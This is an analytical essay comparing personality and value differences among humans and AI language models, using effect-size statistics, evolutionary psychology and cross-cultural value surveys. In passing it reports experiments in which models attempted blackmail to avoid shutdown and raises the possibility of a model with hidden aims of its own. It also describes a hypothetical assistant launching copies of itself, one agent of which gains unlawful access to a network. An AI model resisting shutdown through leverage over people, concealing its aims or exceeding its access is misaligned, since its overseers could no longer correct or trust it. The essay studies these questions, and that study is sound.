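# Psychological variation among humans and among AI systems, and what it means for worries about diverging values

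## What is being compared and how difference is measured

Psychological variation is the extent to which individuals differ in personality, values and judgement. Psychologists have measured it among people for about a century, and in the 2020s researchers began to put many of the same questions to AI systems. Both bodies of work bear on a puzzle about AI risk. Many people fear that AI systems' values will diverge from human ones, with catastrophic results. Yet humans already disagree about religion, liberty, money and the treatment of animals, and hardly anyone regards a neighbour's odd values as a danger to the species. Perhaps AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from each other. Or perhaps the worry comes from the power an AI might hold rather than the size of the difference, or from the claim that even small differences in values lead to very different outcomes once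 an agent pursues them to the extreme.

Choosing between these explanations requires measuring both kinds of difference on one scale. This is difficult because it is not obvious what counts as one AI, and because "different" can refer to several quantities that can vary independently.

### How a language model is made

The AI systems compared here are mostly language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous collection of books, articles, computer code and forum posts, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next piece of text well. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author. To continue a story about David, who must decide whether to recommend a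 former colleague for a job that David also wants, the network needs some model of David's motives, and to continue a forum argument it needs a model of the people arguing. A base model can therefore write in the voices of many different characters.

Developers can get a rough assistant from a base model simply by laying out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model continue the Assistant's lines. One early prompt put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. In post-training, developers change the model's weights to reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful answers and discourage harmful ones. This produces a default character, which is the way the model answers when nobody has told it to play a role.

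In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located this default character among the others a model can play. They had three openly available models take on 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, recorded the models' internal activity during each, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical figures to assistant-like roles, and the default character was almost at the assistant end. They could repeat the analysis on the base version of one model, and the directions were nearly identical. This suggests that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters a model has already learned in pre-training.

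After training a model, the developer can run copies of it, all with the same weights, on as many machines as it can pay for. These copies differ only in the text they process and in chance, because a model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list of likely ones.

### What counts as one AI

With people the unit is fairly clear, because one human has one body and one more or less continuous memory, and fills in one questionnaire. With AI systems it is less clear. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal article, describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose Claude assistant offers, unasked, to speed up the internet connection. The user taps "Yes". Claude launches seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and one of the agents gains unlawful access to a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the eighteen Claudes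 are one agent or eighteen, because they began as identical copies but each then had its own task and memory.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several answers that philosophers have defended to the question of what counts as one AI system. The simplest is the model's weights, but these are an abstract object, do not change during a conversation, and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Identifying the system with a particular piece of hardware also has problems, because providers may send successive parts of one conversation to different data centres, and a single chip serves many conversations at once. These problems make the conversation attractive as the unit. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues for something close to it, a virtual entity bound to a conversation thread.

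The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and he thinks this link is too weak to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a network also carries internal states forward. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the new line began, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin also defend two other candidates for the individual, both tied to a character, partly because one set of weights can sustain a helpful assistant and, after narrow training on insecure code, a malevolent one.

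Measuring variation among AI systems requires choosing what to count as an individual, because the choice can reverse the result, but it does not require settling which candidate is a mind. If each conversation counts, there is an immense population of AI individuals, most of them near-duplicates. If each model counts, the population is small, and its variety is the variety between, say, Claude and Gemini. If each character counts, a single model already contains many individuals.

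Researchers who test AI systems usually take the model in its default character as the unit of comparison. This seems the best available counterpart to a person, since it recurs across conversations and anyone can test it again. One serious weakness is that the character may not account for everything the system does, a question Marks and colleagues leave open. On one view, the network only simulates the Assistant, much as an operating system runs a program. On a rival view, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them, in which case a personality test would measure the character but not those aims.

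### Four quantities under one word

Some questionnaires, including the World Values Survey, an international poll, describe a person who thinks it is important to be rich and ask respondents to rate on a six-point scale how much they resemble that person. Suppose Ana marks 3 this year and 4 next year. This is change within an individual. If her brother marks 5, the difference between them is variation among individuals. A difference between the average answers in Peru and Poland is variation among groups, and any difference between the average person's answer and the average language model's is the distance between humans and AIs.

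Each of the first three has a counterpart on the AI side. A single model's answers can change from run to run, or when a user rewords the question or assigns the model a role. Lu and colleagues found that a model can also drift from its default character during a conversation, when the user is emotionally distressed or asks about the model's own nature. Answers also differ between models and between the model families of different developers.

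It is easy to confuse these when arguing about AI values. A chatbot that contradicts itself when the wording changes doesn't necessarily have alien values, because people also answer inconsistently, and inconsistency alone doesn't show where the average answer lies. Similarity among models doesn't show that they are safe either, though people often infer this. A group can have very little spread and still be far from the human average. If every model marked 6 on the item about riches, the spread among models would be zero, but they would all be at the far end of the human range.

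Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional space of values as those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their closest country than any two national populations were from each other. About 92% of that gap (in squared distance) came from a difference in averages, and very little from a difference in spread. The models' spread was small, with 11 of 21 representative models varying less than the least varied national population.

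The comparison of spreads is somewhat suspect, because a nation's spread is variation among its people, while a model's spread is variation among one model's answers to repeated and differing queries. A single person who took the survey many times would presumably also vary less than a country does. The finding about distance hardly depends on this, because it is based on the averages.

### Distance in standard deviations

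A gap of one point on a six-point scale is large if people nearly all give the same answer and trivial if they scatter across the whole scale. Psychologists therefore divide the gap by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a group's members from the group's own average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

This is Cohen's *d*. When both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, it converts directly into overlap, the share of the two distributions that coincides:

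overlap = 2Φ(−|*d*|/2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The last column of the table shows how often an observer who knew one person's score would correctly guess which of two equally large groups the person came from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| *d* | Overlap | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
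| 0.8 | 69% | 66% |
| 1.58 | 43% | 79% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 93% |

Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but even groups with a "large" difference mostly overlap. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compares trust in science among Americans and Yemenis. Yemenis trust science more, and the difference is highly statistically significant (*d* = 0.51), but the two groups' responses overlap by 80%.

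The same authors warn that a small spread inflates *d*. Of the countries they compared, India and Libya were furthest apart on trust in science, with *d* = 1.60 and an overlap of 42%. But their median answers were 37% of the scale apart, and both populations were on the trusting side of the midpoint. The authors recommend reporting the gap between medians as a share of the scale, alongside the overlap.

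The warning matters more for AI than for countries, because a language model's answers can have a very small spread. In an invented example, people's answers to a question average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and a model's answers average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap is 0.5 human standard deviations, which puts the model's average answer above that of about 69% of people, an unremarkable difference. But the same gap is 5 of the model's standard deviations, and the two distributions overlap by only about 18% (the formula above does not apply, because the spreads are unequal). A reader who saw only the 18% would think the model was very unlike people, even though plenty of people also give nearly all the answers it gives.

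It therefore makes sense to compare AIs with people in units of the human standard deviation and to report the models' own spread separately. The variance ratio describes that spread relative to the human one. It is the variance of one group (its squared standard deviation) divided by the variance of the other. *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* (Del Giudice, 2022) reviews this measure among others. In the invented case, the ratio is 100 to 1.

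### Many traits at once

Minds differ on many dimensions, and small differences add up. *The Distance Between Mars and Venus* (Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing, 2012) uses two imaginary towns to explain how. Hightown is 3 miles north or south of Lowtown, 3 miles east or west of it, and 3,000 feet above it. These distances average 2.2 miles, but the towns are 4.3 miles apart in a straight line, because distances along independent directions combine by Pythagoras's theorem. Psychological distances combine in the same way.

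Consider two groups that differ by *d* = 0.5 on each of ten uncorrelated traits. On any single trait they overlap by 80%. The combined distance, which statisticians write as *D*, is

*D* = √(10 × 0.5²) = √2.5 ≈ 1.58

and the overlap in the ten-dimensional space is about 43%. An observer who knows one trait guesses the right group 60% of the time, and one who knows all ten is right 79% of the time. Each trait is a weak clue, and ten independent weak clues make a fairly strong one. Two groups can thus look alike on every single trait and still be distinct on all of them together.

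Real traits correlate, so they partly repeat the same information. The full formula, the Mahalanobis distance, adjusts for this repetition. If the ten traits were correlated at 0.3 and all the differences pointed the same way, *D* would fall from 1.58 to about 0.82 and the overlap would rise to 68%. Eagly and Revelle (2022), in *Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men*, stress that a trait that only duplicates others cannot increase *D* at all, and that *D* supplements the single-trait differences without replacing them.

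*D* also depends on which traits are included and whether scores are corrected for measurement error. Del Giudice and colleagues compared American men and women on fifteen personality scales and obtained *D* = 2.71 with the correction and 1.49 without it. Leaving out the trait on which the sexes differed most reduced the corrected figure to 1.71. They reported an overlap of 10% for *D* = 2.71, defining overlap as the shared area divided by the total area that the two curves cover. The formula above gives 18% for the same distance, so published overlaps are comparable only when they use the same definition.

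Discover's *Men and Women*, a magazine commentary on that study, describes a deeper limit. Personality scales cover only traits on which people vary, and none of them is "being human". Two groups of people could be far apart on such scales and still be very close within the range of possible creatures. An AI system that lacked some universal human trait could therefore score as ordinary, because a questionnaire built around human variation has no items for what all humans share.

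### Splitting variation into its sources

Distances between averages do not reveal why individual answers differ. For that, researchers use variance decomposition, which splits the total variation in a set of answers into parts with different sources. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, applied it to ten language models that rated more than 100,000 words on scales such as pleasantness and morality, five times per word. They wrote each rating as a sum:

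rating = μ + τ(word) + β(model) + ι(model, word) + ε

In an invented example, the average pleasantness rating over all words and models, μ, is 5. All models agree that "funeral" is unpleasant, and on average they rate it 3 points lower, so τ is −3. One model rates everything half a point higher than the others do, so its response bias, β, is +0.5. It also rates "funeral" 0.7 higher than μ, τ and β together predict. This 0.7 is its idiosyncrasy, ι, a stable reaction to this particular word. The four terms sum to 3.2, so if the model answers 3 on one occasion, the remaining −0.2 is noise, ε.

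Statisticians then estimate how much each part varies. If the variance of ι were zero, apparent differences in character between models would be due to response bias and chance. Kriegmair and Wulff found that ι accounted for 16.9% of the total variance on average. The method needs several answers from the same model to the same item, because otherwise ι and ε can't be distinguished. It also separates two of the quantities that people tend to merge in arguments, change within one individual (ε) and the spread among individuals (β and ι). A questionnaire score that averages a model's answers does not separate these parts, so a model that tends to agree with every statement may appear to have a warm personality.

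### Traits, stated values and choices

The content of the items matters as much as how the difference between answers is calculated. A personality trait is a habitual way of behaving and feeling, such as being talkative, anxious or orderly. A value is something a person considers important and worth pursuing, such as security, tradition, pleasure or the welfare of strangers. Two engineers may be equally calm, punctual and conscientious but work for opposite sides in a war. Even if humans and AI systems had closely matching personalities, their values could still differ.

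The item about riches measures a stated value. Researchers can also infer values from choices, such as how someone divides money or which tasks a model accepts and refuses. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as the stable preferences that its judgements reflect across many contexts. This definition leans towards choices, although they locate the models by their responses to survey items. People may say one thing and do another, and the gap might be larger in language models, whose developers train them on what an assistant ought to say. Worries about diverging values are mostly about what AI systems would choose to do, so stated values are the weaker evidence.

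Choices are also noisy evidence. Eagly and Revelle recount that psychologists in the 1960s found that attitudes and personality traits barely predicted what people did on a given occasion. Later work found strong relations once researchers added up many acts over many occasions. By the same reasoning, one act by a model, however striking, is poor evidence of a settled disposition, and estimating its values requires many choices in varied circumstances. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those experiments show that the behaviour is possible under the test conditions, but only many more trials can show how typical it is of the model.

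## The evolutionary argument that human minds are alike

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that all humans have very nearly the same mental machinery. In their view, genetic differences do not give people different kinds of mind, even though everyone except identical twins has a unique combination of genes and genetic differences influence nearly every psychological trait that researchers have studied. Tooby and Cosmides helped found evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind as a collection of mechanisms that natural selection built to solve the problems of human ancestors. If they are right, we have a reason to expect people to be alike that does not depend on questionnaires.

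### Why complex machinery has to be shared

The argument starts from adaptations, which are traits that spread because they helped their bearers, or their bearers' relatives, to reproduce. Many adaptations, such as the eye, are complex, meaning that they work only if many parts fit together. Tooby and Cosmides think that mental abilities such as finding a mate or cooperating with a neighbour are just as intricate, and they cite early AI research as evidence. Programmers who tried to make a machine move half a dozen blocks around a small area found that the machine needed elaborate procedures, though the task seems trivial to a person.

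No single gene could specify machinery like this. Even bacteria rely on coordinated sets of more than 50 genes, and the human female reproductive system requires thousands. But in sexual reproduction, each egg or sperm cell receives a random half of its parent's genes, so every child has a new combination. If a mechanism needed many particular genes, and people differed in which of them they had, the full set would hardly ever come together in one person.

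Suppose that a mechanism needs a particular version of each of 20 genes, and that 50% of the copies of each gene in the population are the needed version. If the genes sort independently, the share of gametes that carry all 20 is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. A person grows from two gametes, which helps. If one copy of each version is enough, the chance of having it is 3/4 per gene, and about one person in 315 has the full set (0.75²⁰). But that person could not reliably pass the mechanism on. With a partner from the general population, only about one in 38 of their children would have it too. If the mechanism needs two copies of each version, about one person in a trillion has it.

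The next table shows how common each needed version must be before a full set becomes ordinary.

| Frequency of each needed version | Gametes with all of 20 genes | All of 100 genes | All of 1,000 genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | practically none | practically none |
| 90% | 12% | 1 in 38,000 | practically none |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

For a mechanism that depends on a thousand genes, even a 99% frequency for each gene is far too low. Complex machinery can persist only if practically everyone has the genes for it.

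The calculation assumes that genes sort independently. This is not quite true, because genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a very small number of cooperating genes may stay together for a time, but they say that nobody has observed this for 20 or more and that they do not expect anyone to.

They also compare an organism to a car engine. The colour of the radiator hose makes no difference, and a slightly worse part makes the engine run slightly worse. But a part with a radically different design stops the engine unless the other parts change to match. Engineers can redesign all the parts together, but random mutation almost never produces so many matching changes at once. Evolution therefore moves in small steps away from a design the whole population already shares.

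### What is left for inherited differences

Human genes still vary a good deal, and Tooby and Cosmides think the main reason is disease. A species of parasite can go through nearly a million generations within one host's lifetime, adapting to that host's proteins. If children were clones of their parents, parasites that had adapted to the parent would already be adapted to the child. Selection therefore favours variety in proteins, as long as it doesn't disrupt the body's design. Tooby and Cosmides imagine three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the brick one, but the layout is the same for the people living in each.

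Protein variety has side effects in the brain, and harmful mutations add to them. Tooby and Cosmides suggest imagining that everyone starts out identical and then receives 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places. People would end up with different talents, tastes and thresholds. For example, if everyone has a mechanism that regulates aggression, inherited variation might give some people a lower threshold for anger. The mechanism would be an adaptation, but the exact threshold would probably be a by-product.

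This argument is compatible with large inherited differences. Reshuffling genes breaks up a combination in which every part is necessary, but it has little effect on how much people vary in a trait that is the sum of many small genetic effects. Suppose that, for each of 100 genes, half of the copies in the population are a version that makes a person slightly more irritable. People have two copies of each gene, so the average person carries 100 copies of these versions out of 200, and about 95% of people carry between 86 and 114. People therefore differ in irritability in every generation, even though they all have the same psychological machinery. How much this matters in daily life depends on how strongly each copy acts, which has to be measured.

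The argument also explains why studies of inheritance can overlook what people share. Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Genes give humans two legs, but because almost nobody is born with a different number, the heritability of leg number is about zero. In general, the longer and more strongly selection has acted on a trait, the less inherited variation remains in it.

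Tooby and Cosmides apply the same reasoning to populations. In the figures they cite, about 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7% between "races". The spread within groups is far larger than the distance between their averages.

### Innate and manifest psychology

People vary more in behaviour than in number of legs. Tooby and Cosmides account for this by distinguishing innate psychology, the evolved mechanisms and the programs that build them, from manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour that those mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. Two people may differ in whether they fear snakes because they differ in experience or in the threshold at which the fear sets in, but on this account both have the mechanism for learning to fear snakes.

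The theory allows for distinct types of people if almost everyone carries the genes for every type and a genetic or environmental switch determines which set becomes active. Sex is the clearest example. Men and women have nearly all the same genes, and a gene on the Y chromosome switches between two programs of development. In alligators, the temperature of the eggs determines sex. Tooby and Cosmides expect environmental switches to be more common than genetic ones for personality, because a genetic switch commits the individual at conception to a strategy that may not suit the local conditions. But they cannot rule out genetic switches, and they accept that single genes can produce useful differences, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult.

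Some traits may look inherited even though the mechanism behind them is the same in everyone. If all people were aggressive when aggression was likely to succeed, strong people would be aggressive more often, and since strength is partly inherited, aggressiveness would look inherited too. Tooby and Cosmides call this reactive heritability.

### The step to artificial minds

The argument entered the discussion of AI through *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI. In his example, an adaptation needs six genes, each at a frequency of 10%, so the chance that a person has all six is one in a million. He concluded that Einstein must have had nearly the same brain design as a "village idiot". He pictured natural selection as a thin froth of variation above a deep pool of universality.

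Yudkowsky also argued that a complex adaptation must form in order. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, then A has to become nearly universal before selection can do much for B. A commenter named Tyler objected that B could spread with A at only 20%, as long as B did no harm on its own, because B would still have a fifth of its full advantage. This is a fair correction for two genes, but it matters little for a long chain, since a gene that needed 19 partners, each at 20%, would almost never occur alongside all of them.

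Yudkowsky wrote that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. People hardly notice these emotions and expect them in any intelligent being, because every mind they have met has them. His example was the film robot that stays calm until it is under enough stress, then becomes angry with the usual angry face. Human anger depends on complex machinery inherited from common ancestors, and nothing in the evolutionary argument implies that an AI would have it.

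The argument also doesn't imply that two AI systems will resemble each other. In reply to a commenter, Yudkowsky pointed out that the principle doesn't hold for human artefacts, because designers can make many coordinated changes at once. When AI systems do turn out alike, there must be another explanation, such as training on the same text. That training also complicates his example, because language models can write convincing angry dialogue. But the recombination argument gives no reason to think the process behind it works like human anger.

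### How well the argument holds up

The philosopher David Buller disputes most of this. His *Evolutionary Psychology*, a critique of the school that Tooby and Cosmides helped found, draws partly on a 1994 article by the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Wilson objected that if the argument were sound, no sexually reproducing species would have distinct inherited types, but biologists have documented many species that do. In the marine crustacean *Paracerceis sculpta*, large males guard harems inside sponges, small males sneak past them, and medium males imitate females to get in. The three types reproduce equally well, and researchers have identified the genes responsible.

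Arslan and Penke (2014), in *Evolutionary Genetics*, describe three types of male side-blotched lizard, each with its own throat colour and mating strategy, which depend on three versions of a single gene. This shows that selection can maintain inherited types, but it doesn't refute the claim about large sets of genes. Tooby and Cosmides allow for genetic switches, and in this species one switch selects among programs that all the males carry.

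Buller has a better reply to that defence. He argues that since a single gene difference is enough to separate male from female development, there may be other human types that depend on single genes. Tooby and Cosmides expected such switches to be rare, but the recombination argument gives no estimate of their number. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post similarly suggested that many personality types might coexist in human populations, and pointed to variants of DRD4, a gene for a dopamine receptor.

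The genetic evidence counts against switches with large effects. Arslan and Penke report that genome-wide association studies, which compare people at about a million points across the genome, had ruled out the possibility that a few common variants of medium or large effect underlie any psychological trait studied this way. They add that if a single gene caused psychopathy, as one does for the sneaky lizard's strategy, family studies would have found it. Rare switches remain possible, as do switches in traits that nobody has studied. But ordinary differences in personality appear to come from many small genetic effects, the kind of variation that survives reshuffling.

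The case is weaker where Tooby and Cosmides argue from the body to the mind. In later work they pointed out that any page of the textbook *Gray's Anatomy* describes people from all over the world, and inferred that mental mechanisms must be equally uniform. Buller replies that uniformity at a coarse scale doesn't imply uniformity at a finer one. Everyone has a brain with two hemispheres, but this doesn't show that everyone shares the small, specialised mechanisms that evolutionary psychologists propose. All primates have two eyes and two hands, so these features are poor evidence about what is distinctively human.

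Buller also doubts that genes specify those mechanisms at all. He thinks the growing brain forms far more connections than it needs, and competition among cells, driven mainly by input from the senses, removes the extras. Infants, for example, respond to any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and full face recognition develops gradually from that small bias. If Buller is right, people share a way of learning more than a set of finished mechanisms, and adult minds are alike partly because their environments are alike. This is compatible with the arithmetic, which shows that complex inherited machinery must be nearly universal but doesn't show how much of the mind is made of it.

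### Whether the variation is noise

Tooby and Cosmides treated most inherited variation in personality as having no function. Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality*, compared three explanations for it. The variation might be neutral, with no consistent effect on reproduction. It might be a balance between harmful mutations and the selection that removes them. Or selection might preserve it because different traits are advantageous in different circumstances, which biologists call balancing selection. Penke and colleagues concluded that neutrality is largely irrelevant, that the balance between mutation and selection best explains differences in intelligence, and that balancing selection best explains differences in personality.

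The main evidence against neutrality is that personality affects survival, mating and reproduction in many species, as the review *The evolution of personality disorders* notes, so selection can act on it. Arslan and Penke illustrate how variety might last with an island whose more adventurous inhabitants keep leaving for the mainland. Each place then suits the people who live there, and occasional marriages between islanders and mainlanders keep both temperaments in the population. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a people in Paraguay, describes such balancing selection as most likely when the environment is moderately changeable. In a very stable environment one trait becomes universal, and in a very changeable one people do better to adjust during their lives.

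Bates (2007), in *Out of the Armchair*, complained that Penke and colleagues argued more from theory than from data. *Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection for Polymorphic Genes*, a review of genes that affect brain chemistry, points out that humans have about eight million common genetic variants, far too many for selection to maintain them all. The review also narrows the disagreement by explaining how a trait could be neutral on average because its advantages and disadvantages cancel out. For example, a conscientious person may gain in health and long-term rewards but miss immediate opportunities.

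Both sides of this dispute can accept that humans share the same psychological mechanisms. Balancing selection on many small genetic effects would leave people with these mechanisms at different settings, and would maintain those differences. This weakens the idea that personality differences are noise around one ideal design, and it means there is no reason to expect selection to make people's temperaments converge.

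### Shared machinery and opposed values

Even if all people have the same psychological mechanisms, they may not share values, because one mechanism can produce opposite results in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides contrast a child born in a Yanomamö village in the Amazon, who they say can expect frequent violence, with a San child in southern Africa, who can expect a fairly peaceful life. They propose that children use early experience to adjust how readily they fight. The two children might grow up to hold opposite views about vengeance without either having a defective or unusual mind.

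People can also come into conflict because their psychological mechanisms are identical. An adaptation promotes the reproduction of its bearer and the bearer's relatives, so the same mechanism benefits different people depending on who has it. Two mothers may love their children in the same way and therefore each want the last place in a lifeboat for her own child.

Tooby and Cosmides also expect human psychology to vary most where it mattered least to survival and reproduction in the Stone Age. They remark that people differ more in their beliefs about gods and spirits than in their desire to keep breathing. This makes it harder to infer moral agreement from shared biology, because religious differences have divided people throughout recorded history.

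Shared emotions leave similar room for dispute. Even if everyone can feel pity, people may differ in how much they feel and whether they feel it for foreigners, fetuses or lobsters. Many moral disagreements are about these questions.

Z. M. Davis took this further in one of the first comments under Yudkowsky's post. Davis granted that humans are virtually identical compared with the full range of possible minds, but thought that whatever all humans share is irrelevant to disputes among them. In Davis's view, telling someone that their moral position is contrary to human nature is nearly a contradiction, because if it were, they could not hold it. Yudkowsky replied only that he did not mean the post as groundwork for an objective morality for humans, the conclusion Davis expected.

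Davis seems right about what can settle a dispute, though shared traits may still affect how a dispute goes. An appeal to pity can change a listener's mind only if the listener can feel pity. Sharing that capacity doesn't guarantee agreement, but it lets people who disagree influence each other without force or bargaining. Humans share it so reliably that neither side needs to mention it. An AI system may lack it, and in that case the traits that Davis called irrelevant would be the main difference between the two parties.

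## Surveys and experiments on how people differ

People with the same mental mechanisms may still differ a great deal in what they care about, and only measurement can show how much. The largest body of evidence comes from surveys of values that psychologists have run in dozens of countries. Economists have also studied choices about money, and geneticists have compared twins.

### Ten basic values

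Many of these surveys use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He holds that every society must meet people's biological needs, coordinate how they interact and keep groups going, and he derived ten basic values from these requirements. Some of these values conflict. Someone who cares a lot about obedience and tradition tends to care less about daring and variety, and someone who cares a lot about wealth tends to care less about equality. Schwartz therefore arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

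Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for a ranking of values that holds worldwide. Respondents rated more than 50 items, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers averaged the ratings of the items that belong to each basic value. They had general-population samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54 nations. The table gives the rank of each value in each set of samples.

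| Basic value | Typical items | General population | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | helpfulness, honesty, loyalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | freedom, creativity | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | equality, social justice | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | family security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | obedience, self-discipline | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | success, ambition | 6 | 6 | 4 |
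| Hedonism | pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | daring, a varied life | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | respect for tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | wealth, social power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Most nations came close to this order. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten averages with those of the other nations in the same set, and the typical correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92. Among the general-population samples, Chile had the lowest correlation, at 0.80.

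The main exception was Africa, where the correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black African respondents put conformity first on average and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Answers from some of these samples were unreliable, perhaps because rating abstract words on a numerical scale is a strange task for many people. But the pattern recurred across the African samples, so unreliability probably doesn't explain all of it.

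Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common order reflects what groups need to function. A family or village whose members don't support each other will be full of conflict, so adults everywhere teach children to be helpful, honest and loyal. This also limits what the agreement means, because benevolence concerns people close to oneself, while universalism concerns everyone else. People in two nations at war could all rank benevolence first, with each side thinking of its own people.

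The agreement is also between averages, which can hide any amount of disagreement among individuals. If half of a country's people rated tradition 7 and the other half rated it 1, the country would have the same average as one where everybody rated it 4. Even the averages can differ reliably when two groups rank the values in nearly the same order. The teachers' and students' averages correlated at 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values.

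Schwartz and Bardi also argue that people aren't just endorsing whatever sounds good, because answers to this questionnaire predict behaviour, including how people vote, which university subject they choose and whether they cooperate. In Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves favourably did not rate the values as more important than other people did. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than a wish to look good, but it doesn't show how far people would hold to a value when doing so required sacrifice.

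### Similar groups, different individuals

Hanel and colleagues' study, which compared Americans' and Yemenis' trust in science, used data from 86,272 people in 60 countries from the sixth round of the World Values Survey. They chose 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values, trust in strangers and in people close to the respondent, political position, and attitudes to sexual morality, dishonesty and domestic violence. They then compared every pair of countries, men and women, and every pair of age, income, education and religious groups.

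| Groups compared | Average overlap | Smallest overlap on any variable |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 97% | 90%, importance of excitement and adventure |
| Education levels | 96% | 74%, sexual and personal morality |
| Income levels | 96% | 79%, political left or right |
| Age groups | 96% | 65%, importance of excitement and adventure |
| Religious denominations | about 90% | 66%, domestic violence |
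| Countries | 84% | 6%, sexual and personal morality |

The average over all six rows is 93%, but it weights the single comparison of women with men as heavily as all 1,770 pairs of countries combined. The 84% for countries is therefore a better guide to how far human cultures differ.

The widest gap was on whether abortion, homosexuality and other personal matters are justifiable, and it was much larger than the gap between India and Libya on trust in science. On a ten-point scale, the median answer was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the Netherlands and Sweden, and the answers hardly overlapped. Fewer than 1% of all comparisons were between groups whose answers overlapped by less than half and whose medians were more than half the scale apart, and all of these were between countries.

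Individuals can differ widely even when their groups have similar averages. If scores follow a bell curve, two people picked at random from the same group differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. That is almost three times the average gap between two countries' means in this study, which was 0.39 standard deviations. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier work on values and personality that found 9 to 15 times as much variation within countries as between them.

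Sharing a political label doesn't make people much more alike. Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock (2019), in *Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values*, examined 40,185 people in 20 European countries and Israel. Those who placed themselves on the far left varied more than centrists on all ten of Schwartz's values, and those on the far right varied more on nine. On average, nationality accounted for 11% of the variation in values among people on the far left, and 8% among centrists and people on the far right.

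Country averages also change over time. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 1981 to 2022, given by 406,185 people in 76 countries. The averages drifted apart on 27 of the questions, most on those about tolerance and obedience. The spread of country averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. In Australia the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Genes can't change this much in forty years, so these differences must have another cause.

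Most of that divergence happened in the first five rounds of the survey, so the 84% estimate from the sixth round is probably not much out of date. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement within countries grew in some and shrank in others, with no general trend.

The questionnaires may make groups look more alike than they are. The World Values Survey has only one item for each of Schwartz's values, and a single answer is quite noisy. Noise widens each group's distribution, which increases the overlap. If half of the variation in the answers were noise, the true gap between two average countries would be 0.55 standard deviations instead of 0.39, and the overlap would be 78% instead of 84%.

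How much people appear to differ also depends on the questions they are asked. Hanel and colleagues suggest that people of most cultures would give similar answers about whether it is appropriate to burn a religion's holy book, but would probably disagree much more about whether someone who did so should face corporal or capital punishment.

### One value, many meanings

Two people may both call equality very important but mean different things by it, a difference that ratings of abstract values miss. In research that Hanel and his co-authors cite, Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans but endorsed gender equality less. In Turkey, people who cared more about equality in the abstract were slightly less likely to favour equality between the sexes.

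Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, studied the concrete meanings people give to values in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. They gave 630 people, mostly students, four of 23 values each and asked them to list situations in which each value mattered and describe what the people in those situations did. The researchers expected the countries to differ clearly in the behaviour people attached to each value, but found only two large differences. Among the Brazilians, 62% mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as a way of protecting the environment, compared with 3% of the Indians, and 57% of the British linked creativity with art, compared with 6% of the Indians.

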